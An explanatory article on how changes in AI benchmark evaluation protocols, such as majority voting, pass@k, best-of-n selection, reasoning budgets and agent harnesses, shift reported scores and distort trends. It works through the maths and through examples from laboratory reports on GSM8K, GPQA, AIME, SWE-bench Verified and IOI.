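# How Changing Evaluation Protocols Distort AI Benchmark Trends

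## What is an evaluation protocol, and how have protocols changed since 2021?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. Large language models are AI systems that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their developers run new models on benchmarks and publish the share of questions each model gets right. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME contains problems from an American high school mathematics competition. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix reported bugs in real software. Researchers, companies and governments plot these scores by date to see how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the trend into the future.

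A score also depends on the *evaluation protocol*, which is everything about a test other than the model and the questions. It includes the prompt, the way the model generates text, the number of answers it may give, the rule for choosing among them, the number of tokens it may use and the tools available to it. It also includes the *harness* (often called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its observations and tools and collects its answers. In 2021, a typical published score came from one short answer per question. Later scores have come from votes over dozens of answers, from the best of several attempts, and from agents that work through a task over many steps at a command line. Many series of scores span these changes without showing where they occurred.

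### Scores, series and breaks

A score is a function of three things, S = f(M, Q, P), where M is the model, Q the question set and P the protocol. The difference between two scores measures the difference between two models only if Q and P stay the same. If the protocol changes along with the model, the difference splits into two parts:

f(M₂, Q, P₂) − f(M₁, Q, P₁) = [f(M₂, Q, P₁) − f(M₁, Q, P₁)] + [f(M₂, Q, P₂) − f(M₂, Q, P₁)]

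The left bracket is the gain from the newer model, and the right bracket is the gain from the newer protocol. Separating them requires the new model's score under the old protocol, f(M₂, Q, P₁), which laboratories often omit.

The choice of protocol can change which model scores higher. *Gemini*, the technical report on Google's first Gemini models (Gemini Team, 2023), compares the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With five example questions in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. With written-out reasoning and 32 sampled answers, GPT-4 scored 87.29% and Gemini Ultra 90.04%. The report's text compares Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, a rise of 3.6 points that combines a change of model with a change of protocol. There are two correct ways to separate these effects. Under the five-example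 protocol, Gemini Ultra is 2.7 points worse than GPT-4, and the change of protocol adds 6.3 points. Under the 32-sample protocol, Gemini Ultra is 2.75 points better, and the change of protocol, measured on GPT-4, adds only 0.9. Because the change of protocol raised Gemini Ultra's score about seven times as much as GPT-4's, no single correction would convert scores from the old protocol to the new one.

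A *score series* is a dated sequence of scores on one benchmark. A *protocol break* is a point in the series where the protocol changes, and the break is *hidden* if the series does not mark it. Breaks can distort a trend in two ways. If the new protocol adds about the same amount to every model's score, the series steps up once and then continues at its old pace. This is a change of level, and it misleads anyone who draws a line across the step. If the new protocol adds more to the scores of later models than to those of earlier ones, or if protocol changes raise scores further with every release, the series climbs at a different pace from then on. This is a change of slope, which is worse for a forecaster because the error grows with the distance of the forecast.

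Evaluators can mark a break in a benchmark's results with little more than a new version number and a few repeated tests. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade of the harness, environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Models with scores from both versions are *bridge models*, which make it possible to measure the break.

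### From one answer to an agent run

The oldest protocol in this history is *greedy decoding*, in which the model takes the most probable next token at every step and evaluators score the single answer that results. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert recalls that models without chat training could not handle a question on its own, so evaluators put several worked examples in front of it. They usually used five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. They then found that examples with the reasoning written out ("chain of thought") raised scores on mathematics. By early 2025 evaluators had largely dropped the worked examples, since newer models follow a plain instruction. Greedy decoding also suits reasoning models poorly, because they do best with some randomness in their choice of tokens. Lambert quotes Alibaba's advice, in the documentation for its Qwen models, not to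 decode greedily. An evaluator who kept the 2021 protocol for continuity would test newer models in a way their developers advise against.

Code benchmarks introduced the practice of giving a model many attempts at each problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's Codex models and reported *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the largest Codex model has a pass@1 of 28.8%, a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%, according to the table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). In the same table, OpenAI's code-cushman-001 and Meta's smallest Code Llama both have a pass@1 of 33.5%, but their pass@100 scores are 77.4% and 85.9% respectively.

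Pass@100 measures whether a model can produce at least one correct program in a hundred attempts. It does not measure how well a product would answer questions, because the evaluator needs the tests to identify which program works. The label "pass@1" does not fully specify a protocol. Evaluators usually estimate pass@1 from many samples, and Lambert points out that a higher temperature (more randomness in sampling) can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100.

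*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed *majority voting* as a replacement for greedy decoding. The method samples several chains of reasoning for each question and submits the most common final answer. Unlike pass@k, it selects an answer without help from the grader. With 40 samples per question, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K with no change to the model. Published tables label the method maj1@k, cons@k or self-consistency. It needs final answers that the evaluator can match with each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it spread in mathematics and science benchmarks and was used less for free-form text.

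The gain from voting also grew with the size of Google's models. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of UL2 (20 billion parameters) from 4.1% with greedy decoding to 7.3%, LaMDA (137 billion) from 17.1% to 27.7%, and PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, gains of 3.2, 10.6 and 17.9 points. A trend line from the smallest model to the largest would therefore be steeper under voting, in percentage points, even though the models are the same and the protocol's settings are fixed.

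In *best-of-n* selection, the evaluator samples n answers and, instead of taking a vote, uses a scoring model, a set of visible tests or some other selector to pick the one to submit. The research method is about as old as pass@k. Among earlier results on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues list 35% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 and 55% for the same model with a second model of equal size as verifier. In 2023 the *Gemini* report described AlphaCode 2, a programming-contest system that generated a very large number of programs, filtered and clustered them, and used a tuned Gemini model to choose the most promising.

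By 2025, announcements of general-purpose models included best-of-n scores. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported a GPQA score of 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the equivalent of 256 samples, a learned scoring model and a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens. This kind of parallel sampling was not available in the released model, according to the post, so the score measured a system that customers could not use.

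Another way to use more computation is to let the model reason for longer before giving a single answer. The limit on that reasoning is the *reasoning budget*, which became a routine setting after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024. Developers express it differently. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item on the Claude 3.7 release, reports that o1 offered three levels of effort and xAI's Grok 3 offered two. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* instead announced a limit in tokens, which the user could set anywhere up to 128,000. Anthropic later adopted named levels too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists low, medium, high and max, and with Opus 4.7 it added "xhigh" between high and max. A name such as "high" does not fix a number of tokens, so a benchmark series that uses the "high" setting for every model may not keep the budget constant.

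*Agent runs* changed the most parts of the protocol at once. On 13 August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The model receives a code repository and a description of a fault, explores and edits the files, and passes the task if hidden unit tests succeed. It works through a harness, and whoever runs the evaluation must decide what the harness allows. Epoch AI's harness provides a command line and two kinds of editing tool. It blocks network access and deletes the repository's later history so that the model cannot look up the human fix. The model may use two million tokens of new input and output and 20 million tokens of re-read stored text, and after each turn the harness shows it how much of its budget remains.

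Other evaluators use different harnesses, and the choice can change scores substantially. In a guide to the pitfalls of benchmarking, Epoch AI found that switching the harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The SWE-bench project's own leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that search for relevant text and systems that make several attempts and review them. The project keeps a separate "bash only" ranking for comparing models, in which every model uses only a command line. The testing company Vals AI uses one minimal harness for all models because, it says, laboratories follow different methods when they report their own results.

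### The GSM8K row in the Gemini report

The practical difficulty appears when scores from different stages of this history end up side by side. The main table of the *Gemini* report has a row for GSM8K. Here are its entries, with the protocol labels that Google printed under them:

| Model | GSM8K score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | Maj1@32 |
| Gemini Pro | 86.5% | Maj1@32 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | SFT & 5-shot CoT |
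| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 5-shot |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.0% | 5-shot |
| Claude 2 | 88.0% | 0-shot |
| Inflection-2 | 81.4% | 8-shot |
| Grok 1 | 62.9% | 8-shot |
| Llama 2 | 56.8% | 5-shot |

Gemini Ultra's 94.4% comes from a majority vote over 32 samples. GPT-4's 92.0% involved no vote and is labelled as using supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and five worked examples that show their reasoning. The Gemini report still describes 92% as the previous best "with the same prompting technique", which is defensible only if "prompting" refers to written-out reasoning and excludes the vote.

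The row has no single-answer score for Gemini Ultra and no voted score for GPT-4, so it doesn't show which model was better under equal conditions. Gemini Ultra leads by 2.4 points, but voting has added more than that to a model that was already near the ceiling. Wang and colleagues used it to raise PaLM from 94.7% to 99.3% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. GPT-4's label mentions fine-tuning, which may have raised its score if it covered problems of this type. Under equal conditions, Gemini Ultra's lead could be larger than 2.4 points, or it could disappear.

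Google reported results more clearly elsewhere in the same document. On MMMU, a test with college-level questions about images, it gave Gemini Ultra's score under both protocols, 59.4% with one attempt and 62.4% with a vote over 32 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one attempt, so Gemini's like-for-like lead is 2.6 points. The document's introduction still gives the lead as more than 5 points, which is the gap between Gemini's score with the vote and GPT-4V's with a single attempt.

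The GSM8K row labels both scores clearly and accurately, but copying 92.0 and 94.4 into a spreadsheet without the labels hides the difference in protocol.

### What the laboratories changed in their own reporting

Protocols can change even within a series that follows a single company. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic changed its evaluation method at nearly every major release from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7.

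| Release | Tasks | Tools and reasoning | Runs behind the main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | A second headline score used parallel attempts |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | Command line, file editor; no extended thinking | "High compute" scores reported separately |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4 | Average of 5 |
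| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Adaptive thinking at max effort | Average of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Thinking at max effort | Average of 5 |

The move from 489 tasks to 500 changed the question set, not the protocol, but it likewise means that earlier and later scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* documents this change, along with the removal of the planning tool and the decision not to use extended thinking, the company's name for a visible reasoning phase. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on at the highest effort level and averaged the scores from 25 runs.

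Of these changes, best-of-n selection raises the expected score, while averaging 25 runs instead of 5 only makes the average steadier. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke tests already visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2% and Claude Opus 4's from 72.5% to 79.4%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the review *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports 63.7% without this procedure and 70.3% with it.

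Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* page advertised the higher score, 70.3%, with no mention of how the company had obtained it. Comparing that figure with Sonnet 4's 72.7% suggests a gain of 2.4 points between the two Sonnet models. Without parallel sampling in either score, the gain is 9 points, though the tools and the number of tasks still differ.

Anthropic's main figures show almost no change from Opus 4.5 (80.9%) to Opus 4.6 (80.84%). Opus 4.5 seems to have run without the reasoning phase that Opus 4.6 had, so it is unclear what either model would have scored under the other's conditions. The Anthropic system card also reports a score of 81.42% for Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt, which told it to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before starting. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub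 issues*, a timeline of nine Claude results, uses this higher score and so shows a gain of 0.52 points where Anthropic's main figures show none. The timeline does note the modified prompt, and it excludes the parallel-sampling scores.

OpenAI kept a steadier protocol on a smaller question set. Starting with o3-mini in early 2025, it reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of the 500 tasks and, when it gave details, averaged pass@1 over four runs. For the later o3 and o4-mini models, Epoch AI attributes the 23 missing tasks to infrastructure problems. A model that solves 80% of the 477 tasks would score 76.3% on the full set if it failed the other 23, and 80.9% if it solved them all. The actual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks from its own runs, and calculated that excluding them would lower GPT-5 Mini's public leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Still, some of the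 top scores on this benchmark differed by only tenths of a point. The summary table in the Opus 4.6 system card lists Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. It also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%, though Google used a different protocol, with ten runs and a separate tool for submitting the answer.

OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems, and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

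OpenAI's changes to how it reports AIME results have sometimes given the model less help and sometimes more. It reported a majority vote over 64 samples for o1, but over only 8 for o3. With GPT-5 it appears to have dropped voting and reported runs with tools, which gave the model more help. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that can run code can solve some problems by trying the possibilities. OpenAI warned in a footnote against comparing results with tools directly to results without them. The exam also changes every year, so AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have different questions.

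Comparisons between companies combined these differences. In early 2025, *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* ranked three models on AIME 2024. o3-mini scored 87.3% at its high effort setting, o1 scored 83.3% with 64 votes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.0% using parallel thinking with a 64,000-token budget.

The choice of prompt seems to matter less on GPQA. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied just as widely. Epoch AI also found that developers' published GPQA scores match independent runs.

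Anthropic has alternated between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA, but the change matters little. Lambert reports a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between GPQA runs, measured during work on the Olmo 3 models. If the runs are independent, this variation produces a standard error of about 0.7 points in an average of 5 runs and about 0.5 points in an average of 10.

The large differences on GPQA come from reasoning and selection. Claude Opus 4 scores 74.9% without extended thinking, but Anthropic published the higher score it reached with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. Anthropic disclosed that it reported the better result for each benchmark, with or without extended thinking, so the protocol can differ between benchmarks in the same announcement. Its 84.8% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from another protocol, which used 256 samples and a scoring model.

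### Why laboratories change their protocols

Haste and cost explain part of this record, and little of it requires an intention to mislead. A team that loses several of its ten planned runs to a fault shortly before a launch may publish an average of five instead of starting again. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model itself to debug the evaluation software "under time pressure", and warns that teams in that position may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Lambert cites an estimate of more than $100,000 for an in-depth run of a modern set of agent benchmarks, which discourages retesting last year's models whenever the setup improves.

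Some tasks do not run. Epoch AI excludes 16, including some whose tests need network access and some whose software versions are no longer compatible. Anthropic went from 489 tasks to 500 after fixing problems of this kind, so this break in its series was also a correction.

A better argument for changing the tools is that developers train their models to work in particular harnesses, so testing a model in an unfamiliar one, as Lambert notes, understates what it can do. Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, the harness Anthropic used for its own model, and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Terminus-2, so it leads by 7.9 points if both models use that harness and by 0.7 if the OpenAI model uses its own. Anthropic's summary table lists 64.7%, the score more favourable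 to OpenAI.

New models also bring new evaluation settings. A model that plans while reasoning has less use for a planning tool, and one that writes out more of its thoughts may need a higher step limit. For TAU-bench, which simulates customer service, Anthropic added prompt instructions encouraging Claude 4 to write out its thoughts and raised the limit from 30 steps to 100, though only one run took more than 50.

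Commercial interest is harder to document, but it plainly exists. Launch announcements are marketing, so when two defensible protocols give different scores, a company has a reason to report the higher one. Companies also take many of their rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements, so one firm's choice of protocol affects other firms' comparison tables. Some companies now check their setup against an outside reference. In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its setup for Terminal-Bench-Science gave the older Claude Opus 5 a score of 29.0%, compared with 30.0% on the public leaderboard, with a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic used the score that OpenAI reported.

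## How much do voting, pass@k and best-of-n raise a score?

The effect of each method depends on p, the chance that a single sampled answer to a question is correct. This chance varies from question to question, and pass@1 is its average over the benchmark. For example, if a model has p = 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on a benchmark of five questions, its pass@1 is 40%, its pass@10 is 72.9% and its pass@100 is 80%. If the correct answer is the model's most common answer on only the first three questions, its majority-voting score approaches 60% as the number of samples grows.

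Because temperature also affects p, the calculations below keep the sampling settings fixed.

### Pass@k

If the samples are independent, the chance that all k of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the question with p = 0.1, this gives 65.1% at k = 10 and more than 99.99% at k = 100. The question with p = 0 stays at zero however many samples the evaluator draws. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over the questions. Putting the average p of 0.4 into the formula instead would give a pass@10 of 99.4%, when the true figure is 72.9%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut overstates pass@k whenever p differs between questions.

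When p is very small, pass@k is close to k times p, so taking ten samples makes success almost ten times as likely. The gain from one sample to ten peaks at about 70 percentage points, when p is about 0.23, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At large k, further gains come almost entirely from the hardest questions. A question with p = 0.01 needs 69 samples for an even chance of at least one correct answer. On a benchmark with many such questions, pass@k keeps rising for thousands of samples, but more and more slowly.

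The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Bay and Yearick checked this on a small Llama model by comparing five sessions of 256 samples per problem. Each problem's success rate barely changed between sessions, so a fixed p describes it well. The assumption fails if the model is given the results of its earlier attempts.

Evaluators do not know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

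1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 sets of five and 21 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 0.917. Putting c/n = 0.3 into the simple formula gives 0.832.

The simple estimate is too low on average, because c varies from one batch of ten samples to the next, and an unlucky batch lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it. If the true p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, which matches the second figure. Over many batches, however, the simple estimate averages 0.760, while the estimator Chen and colleagues use averages 0.832. Switching from the simple estimator to theirs would therefore add about 7 points on questions like this one. The bias shrinks as n grows, and Chen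 and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100.

### Majority voting

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this happens. It limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. Let γ be the margin in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. To compare the most common answer with one rival, score each sample +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score has an expected value of at least γ, and the rival can tie or win only if the average falls to zero or below. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−kγ²/2). With M possible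 answers there are M − 1 rivals, so the vote returns the most common answer with a probability of at least

1 − (M − 1) exp(−kγ²/2)

Both *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) and *Odds Law* (2026) contain this argument. With one rival and a margin of 0.3, 64 votes are enough to identify the most common answer at least 94% of the time. A margin of 0.1 needs nine times as many votes for the same guarantee. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voted accuracy on a whole benchmark converges exponentially fast to the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

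A correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers. In Bay and Yearick's samples from the small Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

When a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, adding votes makes the result worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the correct answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, a vote over k samples picks the correct answer with probability below exp(−k(√q − √p)²). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a single sample is right 10% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is right less than 0.01% of the time.

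Both effects appear in the five-question example:

| Chance p that one answer is correct | Voting, many samples | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 65.1% | 100.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Benchmark score (pass@1 is 40%)** | **60%** | **72.9%** | **80.0%** |

Voting raises the score by 10, 40 and 60 points on the first three questions and lowers it by 10 on the fourth. The average gain over the five questions is 20 points.

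### Measured gains from voting

In early results, the gain from voting varied widely between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that it added 17.9 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K but only 1.1 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions on which greedy decoding already scored 95.3%. On the harder ARC-challenge set, voting raised the score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 83.6% to 87.5%. It made almost no difference for the 20-billion-parameter UL2 on two artificial tasks. UL2 scored 0% with and without voting at joining the last letters of four words, and went from 50.4% to 50.5% at tracking whether a coin was heads up, where guessing gives 50%.

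The gain also varies between models on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives scores for three models with one answer and with a vote over 64:

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, 64 votes | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
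| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On AIME, voting added 4.1 points for the weakest model, 12.1 for the middle one and 8.9 for the strongest. This fits the theory, because a weak model's most common answer is correct on few questions, and a strong model already reliably answers many of the questions that voting would get right. On GPQA, voting added 5.5 and 5.0 points for the first two models and only 0.7 for o1. On the biology questions in GPQA, o1 scored 68.4% with voting and 69.2% with a single answer. Common wrong answers could explain the drop, but it is small enough to be chance.

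Voting still helps more recent reasoning models. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto et al., 2026) tested three open-weight models on AIME 2024, both 2025 AIME exams and GPQA Diamond. The average score was 64.5% with greedy decoding and 71.8% with a vote over only four samples. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus did not benefit on GPQA, where it went from 62.9% to 62.7%. The greedy scores came from an earlier paper, and greedy decoding suits reasoning models poorly, so voting may account for less than the full 7.3 points.

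Parascandolo and colleagues then gave less weight to votes from long chains of reasoning, which are more often wrong, and the average rose to 73.7%. A label such as "majority voting, k = 4" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out how the evaluator weighted the votes.

Voting levels off long before pass@k does. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) found this with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematics. Voting reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy with 64 samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, and with 16 on GSM8K. Pass@k continued to rise because it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even when the correct answer is too rare to win a vote.

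The gap between pass@k and methods that select one answer becomes very wide with thousands of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. The largest gain from any of these over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

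Bay and Yearick found the same pattern when they analysed that team's GSM8K samples. Llama 3 8B was right 77% of the time with one answer and 87% with voting, and it produced at least one correct answer to every problem. On MATH-500, the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored about 27% with one answer, 45% with voting and 88% on pass@256. The voting score had almost stopped improving by 64 samples.

### Best-of-n and the quality of the selector

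A best-of-n score equals pass@n only if the selector picks a correct answer whenever the n samples contain one. If it does so in a fraction r of those cases, the score is r × pass@n.

In the five-question example, choosing at random from ten samples scores 40%, the same as pass@1, so r is 0.55 even without any skill. A selector with r = 0.8 would score 58.3%, slightly less than voting with many samples. The value of r also changes as n grows, because the newly solved questions have only one or two correct answers among many wrong ones, which makes them the hardest for a selector. The score can therefore stall or fall even while pass@n rises.

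Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a Codex model further trained on standalone functions, on HumanEval. It solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but submitting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Selecting this way gained 6.8 of the 39.8 points available over a single sample. Selecting by total log-probability instead could do slightly worse than picking at random.

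Later selectors do not always beat a simple majority vote. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) drew five answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. A perfect selector would have scored 91.0%, and majority voting scored 85.4%. The best of the alternatives, which included reward models and a language model acting as judge, scored 82.9%, although its margin of error overlaps with the vote's. In OpenAI's o1 announcement, by contrast, o1 scored 93% on AIME 2024 when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 samples, compared with 83% for a majority vote over 64. Part of that difference may come from the larger number of samples.

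The terms can also mislead. Komiyama and colleagues use "best-of-N" to mean majority voting, so anyone who copies a "best-of-N" score needs to check which selection rule produced it.

### One programming model, three olympiad scores

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, show how much submission rules can affect a score. The contest had six problems, divided into subtasks and worth 600 points in total. Contestants could make 50 submissions per problem and kept their best result on each subtask.

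*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming, chose its contest submissions. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs and 256 test inputs, then grouped the programs that produced identical outputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the contest's public tests and its own tests, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

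This earned 213 points and put the system in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

None of these is a single-answer score. Even the 156 points come from up to 50 graded attempts per problem, so that figure is similar to a pass@50. The 362 points are close to what a perfect selector could have scored by choosing from the same programs. OpenAI's selection method gained 57 of the 206 points between these two scores, or 28%. The model can look like an average contestant or a gold medallist, depending on how many submissions the contest's judge grades.

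Much of the benefit of selection can come from a simple filter. In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

OpenAI's later o3 model scored 395.64 points on the same olympiad problems within the limit of 50 submissions. It generated only 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This score was higher than the older model's score with 10,000 submissions. However, the rise from 213 to 395.64 reflects both a better model and a different method of sampling and selecting programs.

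Large-scale sampling was still part of the protocol at the 2025 olympiad. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA model scored 439.28 points within 2,000 generations and 507.66 within 5,000. The model generates programs in rounds of 40, and each round uses the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions. The attempts are not independent, so the pass@k formula does not describe the gain. Readers cannot tell from "gold medal at the IOI" how many generations a system used or whether it received feedback.

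### Pass@k as a ranking measure

A high k can hide large differences between models. If one model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and another 70% of the time, they differ by 20 points at pass@1 but only 0.4 points at pass@8. The ranking then depends on the few questions that the models rarely solve, where luck has the most influence.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) measured how unstable such rankings are. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems, then resampled the runs to find how many it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. Rankings by average accuracy took about 44 runs on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO. Rankings by pass@k, with k between 2 and 8, took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 runs.

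As a replacement, Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian estimate of p with an uncertainty interval. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, c correct answers in n runs give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), so 3 out of 10 becomes 0.333. Models with the same number of runs rank in the same order as under average accuracy, so the practical difference is the interval. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

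The study's comparison favours average accuracy by design, because it tests how well each method matches a final ranking that is itself based on average accuracy. Pass@k measures a different property, so two models can correctly rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Suppose model A always solves one question on a two-question benchmark and never solves the other. It then scores 50% at any k. Model B solves each question in 40% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@10 is 99.4%. The study is good evidence against using pass@k to rank models by how well they answer in one attempt, but it does not show that pass@k is a poor measure of what a model can solve in many attempts.

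Bay and Yearick seem to disagree with Hariri and colleagues about how many runs are worth making. Bay and Yearick calculate that about two samples per question provide most of the available information about a benchmark average, because questions differ so much in difficulty. But they treat the questions as a random selection from a larger pool, where adding questions helps more than repeating them. Hariri and colleagues keep the questions fixed. The questions are also fixed when scores on one benchmark are compared over time, so repeating them well beyond two runs continues to make those comparisons more precise.

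### What users get and what a checker could extract

Pass@1 describes what a user gets from asking a chatbot a question once, provided that the test used the product's own settings. A voted or best-of-n score does so only if the product samples and selects answers that way before replying. Bay and Yearick similarly distinguish pass@k, which shows what a model could reach with a reliable checker, from selection, which "measures what ships".

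Pass@k better reflects real use when the user has a good checker, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of software tests. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks. A programmer would need tests about as good as the benchmark's hidden ones to get this benefit.

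Checkers also make mistakes, and a larger k makes it more likely that a checker will accept a wrong solution. Minerva 62B scored 84.5% on MATH with pass@256 and 43.4% with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems that voting got wrong and on which only one sample had the correct final answer. They estimated that about 30% of those samples reached the answer through faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that the true pass@256 was more than 68%. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

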